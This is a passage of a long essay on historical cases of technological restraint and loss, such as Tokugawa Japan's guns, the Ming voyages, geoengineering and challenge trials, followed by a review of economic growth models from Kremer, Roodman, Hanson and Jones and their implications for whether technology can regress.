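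An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists three other explanations Perrin gave for Japan's turn away from guns: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had damaged, foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised Western culture, which they associated with guns, Christianity and trade. Perrin concluded that people can control technology and offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Watt doubted that the example of a closed feudal country in a long peace could support such a broad conclusion.

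### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have rejected much of Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings in English. Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free, but local records show guns in many villages. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200.

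A Japanese ordinance of 1588 ordered peasants to hand over all their weapons, but officials mostly used it to stop them carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. After a large rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639. Peasants used guns mainly against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. The Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at any one time.

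Enomoto attributes the low level of armed violence to peace and government. Once Japan had a single ruler, villages could take disputes over land and water to court, and the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in a village that fought over them with weapons. Lords and peasants seem to have had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Peasants who took guns to a protest usually fired them only as signals. Villages controlled their own guns closely, and one village gave a man's gun to someone else because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

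Perrin was partly right about gunmaking. Yabuta's (2023) study of gunsmiths and cutlers in the port of Sakai, *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, shows that gun orders from outside the town fell from 1652 onwards, to fewer than 500 a year in the 1690s. The town's 70 to 100 gunsmiths then received, on average, no more than about seven of these orders each a year. In the first half of the eighteenth century they lived mainly by repairing old guns.

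But the later figures do not suggest that the government was trying to end gunmaking. In 1746 the authorities allowed Sakai's gunsmiths to make guns for peasants and hunters, which Yabuta interprets as help for a struggling trade. One family, the Inoue, received about 30 orders for new guns in 1752 and more than 200 a year by the early 1840s. In the early 1860s Sakai's gunsmiths received more than 1,500 orders. Yabuta links the recovery to fear of Russia and a government campaign to promote military skills.

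Japan clearly missed out on improvements to the gun. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, notes that the matchlock remained the only type of handheld gun in Japan until 1854, while European makers went on to flintlocks, percussion caps and breech-loaders. Hayashi's *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* (2024), a computer-graphics reconstruction of matchlock making, reports the usual explanation that large innovations stopped because there was less demand for guns in battle.

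When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly. According to Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, the government planned in 1855 to make 10,000 Western-style muskets, and contractors had made 8,000 of them by about 1861. But Japanese makers could not yet produce the newest breech-loading rifles. In an 1865 contest, matchlock experts repeatedly missed an iron target 200 yards away, and their few hits left only faint marks. An eleven-year-old with an American breech-loader put every bullet halfway through the metal. In 1867 and 1868 the Satsuma domain bought more than 6,500 guns from foreign merchants.

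Japan therefore fails the first test, because people kept their guns. It also mostly fails the second, because an army at peace has little reason to buy new ones. The shogunate's restrictions probably reduced production further, but nobody can separate their effect from that of peace. The case is better evidence that improvement can stop for two centuries during peacetime.

The matchlock craft did disappear later. After 1868 Japanese gunsmiths turned to making knives and tools, and Hayashi reports that nobody now carries on their trade, although smiths still make traditional swords. In the early nineteenth century a gunsmith had published detailed instructions to spread methods that his trade had kept secret, but the instructions do not fully explain how smiths wrapped a long, hot iron strip around the barrel. The craft was lost because foreign designs replaced the matchlock, at a time when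 Japan had more guns than ever.

### The Ming fleets

The other classic story is about Ming China. Between 1405 and 1433 the eunuch admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first had more than 27,000 men and some of the largest wooden ships ever built. A new emperor stopped the voyages in 1424, and his successor sent one last fleet. In 1436 the court halted the building of ocean-going ships. Popular accounts treat this as the moment when China left the sea to Europeans.

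Historians have proposed several compatible motives for ending Zheng He's voyages. The voyages were expensive and brought back mostly prestige, in the form of foreign envoys, tribute and exotic animals. The government had moved its capital to Beijing, near the Mongol frontier, and needed money for the army. After engineers reopened the Grand Canal in 1415, the government no longer had to send grain north by sea, so it needed fewer seagoing ships. Civil officials also resented the power of the eunuchs who ran the expeditions. According to a later story, an official hid or burned the records of the voyages in the 1470s to prevent a revival, but historians are unsure whether to believe it.

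Chinese merchants kept sailing after Zheng He's voyages ended. The first Ming emperor had banned private overseas trade in 1371, more than thirty years before the first of those voyages, but merchants evaded the ban throughout. By the middle of the sixteenth century some smugglers were strong enough to fight the coastal garrisons. In 1567 the government legalised private voyages from a port in Fujian. After the Spanish founded Manila in 1571, dozens of Chinese ships went there in a typical year to exchange silk for American silver. In 1846–48 a Chinese trading junk, the *Keying*, sailed from Hong Kong to New York and London.

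Ming China kept ocean sailing but gave up a state programme of voyages. Like Apollo, the voyages had one customer, the state, and the ability to build and supply such fleets lapsed when the state lost interest. This was closer to a cancelled project than to a refusal of technology. The ban on private trade was a real refusal, since merchants clearly wanted to trade. It formally lasted nearly two centuries, partly because officials could not enforce it, which made it easier for merchants to tolerate.

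### Three resisted temptations

Japan and China are hard cases to judge because so much of the evidence about motives is missing. The research group AI Impacts has looked for more recent ones, hoping to learn how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development. For AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case has to meet three conditions:

1. Somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology.
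2. They did not pursue it.
3. They held back because of harm that would not directly affect them, such as risks to distant people or ethical objections.

These criteria exclude technologies that cost too much. They also exclude people who were only afraid for themselves. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates:

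| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 |

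Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, perhaps a thousandth of the global benefit, but many of the risks are unknown. Climate scientists had an informal taboo on publishing about it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than fifty by 2009. Researchers tried to hold two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, persuaded advisory committees and governments to stop them. Most climate scientists also opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce. Governments would not use it without experiments to show that it was safe, so blocking the experiments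 also kept it from being used.

This restraint may be weakening. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments.

Local protests against nuclear power grew into national movements, and politicians acted on them. Italy banned nuclear power after a referendum, and after the Fukushima accident Germany decided to close its reactors. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in US reactor construction costs to safety regulation, but this probably overstates the effect of regulation.

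In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which can show much sooner whether the vaccine works than waiting for people to catch the disease. In 1974 an American law set up ethics boards to approve research on people, partly because of the Tuskegee study, in which doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Researchers still ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. But nobody tested a COVID-19 vaccine in a challenge trial until regulators had approved several after ordinary trials. AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials could have made vaccines available more than a month earlier.

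AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concluded that social norms against a technology were strongest when regulators could enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission, for example, would probably have lost its standing and perhaps its business. It also concluded that scientists had unusual influence early in a technology's life, because politicians and the public deferred to what they saw as expert opinion. Regulators were cautious partly because people would blame them for approving something harmful but not for blocking something useful. Stopping people from using a technology also slowed its improvement, so it stayed expensive or untested and became easier to reject.

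The estimates of forgone value are very rough. AI Impacts puts the lives that challenge trials could have saved at 100,000 or more in its table, but only at "many thousands" in its summary. More importantly, the totals measure what the world lost, while the first criterion concerns what somebody expected to gain. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building sea walls. A vaccine maker might have earned little extra from launching a month or two earlier. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

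The three cases therefore pass the first test better than the second. People did hold back, and not mainly because the technologies didn't work. But those who decided stood to gain far less than the totals suggest, and some would have faced heavy blame if anything had gone wrong.

### Maas's paths untaken

Matthijs Maas has collected far more examples. By his count, his list has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need "much further analysis". He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case, but called the ratings subjective.

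Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts some cases of delayed or abandoned technology by cause. Sometimes people failed to notice an opportunity, as with the flying shuttle, which appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving. Sometimes they misunderstood the law. Investors in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Political quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons. Governments also deliberately dropped projects such as weather warfare, radioactive dust as a weapon and a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

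Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. New weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember, but a machine that nobody built leaves few records. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would predict from rational self-interest, and better than many people expected at the time.

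His point about missing records is sound, but only some of his cases involve restraint. Nobody refused the flying shuttle, for example, and nuclear-powered aircraft were very expensive as well as dangerous. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but short range and slow charging would explain it at least as well. He also lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which the village records contradict. If such a famous case is wrong, some of the less studied ones probably are too.

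### Counting the failures

Even if all 160 cases were genuine, they would not show how often restraint works, because the list leaves out failed attempts. The success rate would be 80 per cent if people had tried to hold back 200 technologies in all, but only 1 per cent if they had tried with 16,000. Survivorship bias usually favours inventions that somebody built, whereas a list of refusals favours those that nobody built or that people gave up.

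The remedy is to choose a complete set of attempts first and then see what happened to each. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, for example, governments declared bans on three weapons:

- Bombs dropped from balloons or "by other new methods". The ban was for five years, and the main military powers did not all renew it. An Italian airman dropped bombs on Libya in 1911.
- Shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, which avoided the wording, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.
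- Bullets that expand in the body. Armies have mostly kept to this ban.

One of the three bans lasted, and it was probably the one that limited armies least, since ordinary bullets already did most of what they wanted. Three cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they include the bans that failed.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments considered or began, most of which they abandoned. Ten countries are known or widely believed to have built the weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. If each programme represents a different country, between 68 and 74 per cent stopped before building a bomb. That rate is impressive for such a powerful weapon, although some of these governments had only considered the idea. Even a high rate of restraint may matter little to the world as a whole, because each government's refusal applied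 only to its own country and nuclear weapons still exist.

### The conditions under which restraint lasts

The cases differ in what made it easier to hold back. The table is a rough reading of five conditions.

| Case | No dangerous rival | Few producers | Uncertain benefits | International rule | Taboo among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New military guns in Japan | Yes, until 1853 | Yes | Yes, in peacetime | No | No |
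| Geoengineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, until 2006 |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Vaccine challenge trials | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, where states stopped | Often, because of an ally | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, from 1970 | No |

The absence of rivals matters most when the technology given up is a weapon, as Dafoe's argument about competition would predict. Japan neglected military guns for about two centuries but returned to them within a few years of a foreign threat. Competition does not always prevent restraint, however. Vaccine companies were racing one another in 2020, but none tried a challenge trial without permission, because they all needed approval from the same regulators. A rival that breaks the rules is a threat only if it gains by doing so. Countries have no regulator above them, so they usually need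 an ally or a treaty for similar protection.

When there are few producers, a government can watch them. From 1696 Sakai's gunsmiths had to report orders for large guns at once and for smaller ones every month. In 1743 a senior official heard that one lord had ordered 800 new guns from two of them. According to Yabuta, investigators questioned the two gunsmiths and found that the order was to repair 250 old ones. Reactors are easy to watch for the same reason. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a powerful AI system may look much like one updating a search engine, and that a single dangerous system might be enough to cause a disaster. This would make restraint harder to check, including the kind some AI companies proposed in 2026.

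Restraint is easier when a technology's benefits are uncertain, but someone may later resolve that uncertainty. Maas thinks that restraint was also easier where a technology took a long time to develop, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to one institution. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI, which companies can sell at every stage of development. Geoengineering has had no such market during its development, which helps explain why a few campaigners could hold it back.

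Treaties work better when somebody can check compliance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants. North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and then tested a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. AI Impacts cites this as its best example of a government ignoring a norm it thought it could evade.

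A taboo among researchers can stop work without legal enforcement, and before anybody has a product to defend. How long it lasts seems to depend on who breaks it. Paul Crutzen, who broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, was among the most respected scientists in his field, and others followed him at once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a court in China sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed in the next few years.

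## How often technology has gone backwards, and what growth models assume

The cases so far show that people can lose techniques, but not how often they do. To count losses, a historian would need complete lists of the techniques in use at two dates, and nobody has either list. Economists have instead used checklists of important technologies and estimates of income and population. Most of the models they have built to explain these figures include no losses.

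### Technologies in use at three dates

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) compiled the best-known checklist, which records the technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500 in the territories of more than 100 present-day countries. The lists for the two earlier dates have 12 items, such as writing, pottery, pack animals, wheeled vehicles and iron tools. The list for 1500 has 24, including paper, printing, the magnetic compass, muskets and ocean-going ships.

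Each country scores between 0 and 1 in each of five sectors (agriculture, transport, communications, industry and war), and its overall score is their average. Korea in 1000 BC, for example, scored 1 for agriculture and industry. It scored 0.5 for transport, because it had pack animals but no vehicles, and 0.5 for war, because it had bronze but not iron. It scored 0 for communications because it had no writing, so its overall score was 0.6.

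Countries that were ahead at one date were usually ahead at the next. The scores for 1000 BC and AD 0 correlate at 0.62, and the scores for 1500 correlate at 0.69 with those for each earlier date. The 1500 scores account for 18 per cent of the variation in income per head in 2002. This rises to 50 per cent if each country is scored by where its people's ancestors lived in 1500, a change that matters most for countries such as the United States and Australia. Comin and colleagues think that older techniques make newer ones cheaper to adopt. The pattern also holds across sectors within the same country, so good government or a favourable climate can't be the whole explanation.

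The early leads faded, and the scores for 1000 BC and AD 0 do not reliably predict income today after controlling for geography. *Another, Simpler Look*, a reply using up to ten thousand years of data on city sizes, incomes and social complexity, concludes that regions kept their rankings only for limited periods.

Neither study measures loss. If every country lost a tenth of its techniques, the rankings and correlations would stay the same. The scores also can't be compared between dates. Africa's average fell from 0.77 in AD 0 to 0.32 in 1500, but mainly because the later list includes technologies such as printing and ocean-going ships.

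The coding rules also hide losses. Comin and colleagues assumed that people still used any technology they had adopted 50 to 100 years earlier. By that rule, China could score in 1500 for the fleets that last sailed to the Indian Ocean in 1433. The researchers also gave the top score to every region with a written history, which in 1000 BC included the whole Greco-Roman world, even though mainland Greece had lost Linear B and not yet adopted the alphabet. A technique lost after AD 0 and recovered before 1500, like the potter's wheel in Britain, would not show up as a loss in the data even if it were on the lists.

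### Populations that shrank

Population is a rougher guide to technology, but estimates of it go back much further. Before modern times, the number of people a region could support depended largely on how well they could farm, hunt and store food. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) reproduces estimates for the world and for three large regions.

Between 200 BC and 1990, world population fell in only one of the periods in the table, from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, when the Black Death struck. It did not change in three others. Europe's population fell in three of the 22 periods between 200 BC and 1975, China's in six and India's in none. China lost about a quarter of its people between 1200 and 1300, during the Mongol conquests.

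The periods are up to 200 years long, so shorter falls do not appear. Plague and war caused most of the falls, and many survivors kept their skills. The figures are therefore closer to a count of disasters in which people might have lost techniques. But they show why local and global loss are so different. A fall in one region usually coincided with growth in another, so the world total rarely fell.

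### Years of growth and years of shrinking

For recent centuries, economists can follow income per head from year to year. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, split the long-run growth rate *g* into two parts:

*g* = (1 − *f*) × *u* + *f* × *d*

Here *f* is the share of years in which income fell, *u* is the average change in the years when it rose, and *d*, which is negative, is the average change in the years when it fell. Their figures for Britain illustrate the formula.

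| | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which income rose | 52% | 54% |
| Average change in those years | +2.85% | +2.47% |
| Average change in the other years | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| Contribution of growing | +1.48 | +1.34 |
| Contribution of shrinking | −1.33 | −0.91 |
| Growth per year | 0.15% | 0.43% |

As the Industrial Revolution began, Britain's economy grew slightly more slowly in years of growth but shrank much less in years of decline. Broadberry and Wallis also studied 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia, where growth per head rose from 1.40 per cent a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55 per cent in 1950–2008. Less shrinking accounted for 79 per cent of this increase, and more growing for the rest. Income fell in about a third of years in the earlier period and an eighth in the later one. Between 1950 and 2011, the poorest countries grew as fast as the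 richest in years of growth, but their incomes fell in 37 per cent of years, compared with 16 per cent in the richest.

A bad harvest or a banking crisis can reduce income, so a fall in income is usually not a loss of technology. Productivity, the output people get from a given amount of labour, skill and equipment, is a closer measure. In Holland it grew by 0.64 per cent a year between 1540 and 1620, fell sharply until 1665 and barely grew from then until 1800. But productivity also falls when workshops stand half idle, so the fall after 1620 does not prove that the Dutch lost any technology.

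Broadberry and Wallis think technology explains little of why economies came to shrink less. If better technology had raised growth every year, economies should have grown faster in good years, but they grew more slowly. They also point out that Chinese ironworkers smelted iron with coke seven hundred years before Abraham Darby did in England, and sustained growth did not follow. They think political stability mattered more. Between 1875 and 2015, only 2 per cent of new governments in the 18 rich countries came to power irregularly, for example through a coup, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere.

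Their arithmetic is correct, but it does not rule out a large role for technology. Suppose one economy's income alternately rises by 5 per cent and falls by 3 per cent, averaging 1 per cent growth a year, while another's alternately rises by 3 per cent and 1 per cent, averaging 2 per cent. By the formula, the second economy does better entirely because it never shrinks, but it is just as accurate to say that its underlying growth is one percentage point higher and its swings are smaller. Technology could have raised the underlying growth while stable government reduced the swings. Errors in the early figures also make good and bad years look more extreme than they were. The safest conclusion is that reversals were normal before the nineteenth century, and that growth became sustained only when they became rarer and milder.

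### What leaves no trace

Evidence about techniques depends on what survives. Stone, fired clay and metal can last for thousands of years, but wood, cloth, rope and leather usually rot. Songs, navigation methods and ways of treating illness leave nothing behind unless somebody writes them down. Historians can't count a technique as lost if they don't know it existed.

*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed. Overall progress probably was slow, since farming, cities and metalworking all came late. But most surviving tools from that time are stone. People may have invented and forgotten many ways of using wood and fibre, so the slow progress in the record could also be the result of frequent invention and frequent loss.

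A patchy record would be less misleading if it were a fair sample. Suppose a society has 100 techniques, 20 of which leave durable remains, and loses ten at random. On average, archaeologists will find two losses among the 20 techniques they can see. They will miss the other eight but get the proportion right, at one in ten.

The archaeological record gives a biased estimate of how many techniques were lost if crafts that make durable things are more or less likely to disappear than others. Potters, masons and smelters make things that last, but they need expensive equipment and many customers. Basket-makers need neither, and their work rots. The record may therefore exaggerate the share of techniques lost when trade collapses. It may understate losses when only a few people, such as healers or navigators, remember a skill, because their deaths would leave no archaeological sign.

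Sparse records also make gaps look longer than they were, as with the gap after the Antikythera mechanism. The last surviving example of a craft is almost always older than the last one made, and the first surviving example from a revival dates from after the revival began.

Comin and colleagues considered a similar problem, that advanced societies leave more evidence and rich countries may be better at finding it. They marked a technology as absent only if they had direct evidence that people lacked it. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to techniques that leave few remains.

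### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Kremer wanted to explain why population grew faster and faster over most of history. He combined two old ideas, that better technology allows more people to live and that more people have more ideas.

1. A society with technology *A*, population *P* and a fixed amount of land produces output *A* × *P*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Income per person is therefore *A* × *P*^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land.
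2. Population grows when income is above some basic level, *m*, and shrinks when income is below it. Income therefore stays at *m*, and population settles at *P* = (*A*/*m*)^(1/(1−α)). Better technology produces more people, not richer ones.
3. Everybody has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate *gP*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is.
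4. By step 2, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so it grows at the rate *kP*, where *k* = *g*/(1−α).
5. If population starts at *P*₀, it is *P*₀/(1 − *kP*₀*t*) after *t* years. When *t* reaches 1/(*kP*₀), the bottom of the fraction is zero and population is infinite.

In ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but in Kremer's model each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. He estimated that each extra billion people raised population growth by 0.524 percentage points a year. The table compares the doubling times this estimate implies with the actual ones, using his population figures and 2022 as the year the world reached eight billion people.

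| World population | Years to double in the model | Approximate years it took |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 500 million | 382 | 630 |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 191 | 250 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 | 110 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 | 43 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 | 48 |

The model predicts faster growth than occurred in the Middle Ages, is roughly right from the nineteenth century to the 1970s, and is wrong after that. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The world's population on that date was a little over eight billion.

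Kremer expected growth to level off. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and richer parents have fewer children. Population growth then slows while technology keeps improving.

He also tested the model on regions that rising seas had separated by about 10,000 BC. Larger regions started with more people, so under the model their technology should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by area. The chance of the two orders matching by luck is 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose inhabitants had died out, lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

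This is impressive for such a simple model, but it rests on five cases. Large regions also differ from small ones in other ways, such as having more species that people could domesticate. The result fits the claim that population matters, but it does not show that it matters in the exact proportion that sends the curve to infinity.

### Adding losses to the model

In Kremer's equation, technology cannot decline because *gP* is never negative. He noted in a footnote that the Tasmanians had lost techniques, and that in a model that allowed for such losses, societies could shrink or even die out. He thought such cases mattered little for the world as a whole.

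A small change shows how this would work. The following is an illustration, not a model that anybody has fitted to data. Suppose that people lose a fixed share of their technology, δ, every year. Then:

growth of technology = *gP* − δ

Technology grows only if the population *P* is above a threshold, δ/*g*. Above it, technology and population grow together, faster and faster. Below it, people lose techniques faster than they invent them. The land then supports fewer people, who invent even less, and the decline continues.

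The threshold depends on the rate of loss. If α is two-thirds, Kremer's estimate implies that each billion people add about 0.175 percentage points to the annual growth rate of technology. The threshold would then be 57 million people for a loss of 1 per cent a century, and 5.7 million for a loss of 0.1 per cent. In Kremer's table, the world had only 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and its population was growing. If the model is right, the world as a whole must have been losing less than 0.07 per cent of its technology a century.

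The threshold, however, applies to people who can learn from one another, not to everybody alive. Mainland Australia had about 200,000 people in 1500, far below either threshold, but its people had kept or invented hundreds of tools. A fixed rate of loss is therefore probably the wrong assumption. In Henrich's model the threshold differs by skill, and in Aiyar and colleagues' model people lose techniques when the number of customers falls. Either is more realistic than a constant δ, but much harder to estimate for the whole world.

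### One curve or several jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the history of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth rate was about a hundred times the previous period's.

Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that another mode might begin within the next century, with an economy that doubles in days instead of years. If an economy that doubles every 15 years grew a hundred times faster, it would double in about 55 days. The evidence for this forecast is weak because it comes from two previous transitions.

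David Roodman, a researcher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, kept the idea of a single accelerating process. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, has growth depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B*

Here *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as it does with population in Kremer's model. If *B* is above 0, output becomes infinite in a finite time. The time left is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the present growth rate. At 3 per cent growth, this is 33 years if *B* is 1, about 61 years if it is 0.55 and 333 years if it is 0.1.

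Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so the model gives a range of possible paths instead of a single curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* puts the chance that output will become infinite by 2047 at 50 per cent. This date is earlier than the formula implies, because the fitted curve overstates how fast the world is growing at its present size.

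Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses long-run history to test the common view that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He describes that view as reasonable for people who look at present conditions. Nobody expects infinite output, and Roodman also considers it possible that growth will end in an environmental or technological disaster.

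The shocks in Roodman's model can make output fall, which Kremer's simple equation does not allow. But they apply to total output, so the model does not distinguish a plague that kills workers from a war that ends a craft. We can therefore use it to study setbacks in general, but not how often people lose techniques.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to distinguish a single smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

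In Kremer's own table, population grew by 0.069 per cent a year in the thousand years after 4000 BC, when the world had about 7 million people, and by 0.056 per cent a year in the two centuries after AD 1, when it had 170 million. Kremer's equation implies that growth should have been 24 times faster in the later period. Kremer replied to doubts of this kind by averaging growth over longer periods. The average was less than 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600. Growth did accelerate, but mostly in one large jump at about the time farming began.

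The estimates also depend on each other. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for a book on the long-term future, traces the main series to their sources. Angus Maddison, whose income estimates are the most widely used, relied heavily on a population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the period before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas, and the economist Brad De Long combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes to estimate world output. De Long pointed out in a paper on Equitable Growth's website that estimates can agree without being correct.

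Kremer also noted that McEvedy and Jones believed population rose after a great invention and then levelled off until the next one. If they used that belief to fill gaps in the evidence, their figures would show sharper jumps than really occurred. Kremer took this as a reason to trust his result, because he had found acceleration despite the bias. But any jumps found in these figures may reflect only the compilers' assumptions.

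Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that it makes little difference whether *B* is exactly 1, since output still becomes infinite if *B* is anything above 0. This is mathematically correct, but a fitted *B* above 0 could come from two large jumps as well as from steady acceleration. If growth accelerates by itself, the next speed-up follows from what has already happened, whereas another jump would depend on a rare event that may not happen again, or might come only after thousands of years of slow growth and occasional losses.

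Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy, weighs the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes. His best guess is that the past is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The data for the period before 1500 can't support a much stronger conclusion.

### Why growth may slow down

Many economists start by expecting at least exponential growth. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues for this expectation and gives Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an example. It also discusses the concern that the inputs might have to grow exponentially too.

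Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured the research inputs to growth in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. To keep growth constant, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

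In Moore's law and many similar trends, steady progress has therefore required steeply rising research effort. Researchers may also now do more work that does not show up in growth figures, such as making products safer. But research productivity has fallen in crops, medicines and computer chips alike, so measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

The number of researchers can't keep doubling if population stops growing. Kremer discusses an equation that Jones proposed in 1992, in which new technology becomes harder to find as the stock grows:

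growth of technology = *g* × *P*^ψ / *A*^(1−φ)

The number φ measures how much existing technology helps inventors, and ψ measures how much extra people help. If φ is below 1, technology can grow at a steady rate only while population grows. Combining modern growth rates with the long history, Kremer estimated φ at 2/5 and ψ at 6/5. With these values, population growth of 1 per cent a year makes technology grow by 2 per cent a year.

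If population then stopped growing, technology would still improve, but growth would fall from 2 per cent a year to 1.25 per cent after 50 years and about 0.9 per cent after a century. If population instead fell by 1 per cent a year for ever, technology would never exceed about 3.2 times its starting level.

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones found that if population keeps shrinking, living standards stop rising. Birth rates are already below replacement level in most rich countries and many others. His model, like Kremer's, assumes that knowledge is never lost. If people also forgot a small share of their techniques each year, a shrinking population would eventually forget more than it discovered, and technology would decline.

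Models in which AI does the work of researchers avoid this result, because machines can multiply when people don't. But these models are sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* shows this with a model in which output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI systems. If α is slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the last and growth eventually slows. If α is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time. Economists can't measure α accurately enough to tell which case would apply in an economy that does not yet exist.

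### Why sustained growth is recent

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, asked why windmills, mechanical clocks, gunpowder and printing, all invented long before the Industrial Revolution, had not started continuous growth. He won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his answer. The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who had built a model of growth in which new products replace old ones.

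Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. For most of history, people had many working techniques but little understanding of why they worked. A craftsman who found a better method could use it but not easily see how to extend it or what else it applied to, so most bursts of invention ended. Comin and colleagues cite Mokyr's observation that many advances "petered out" in this way.

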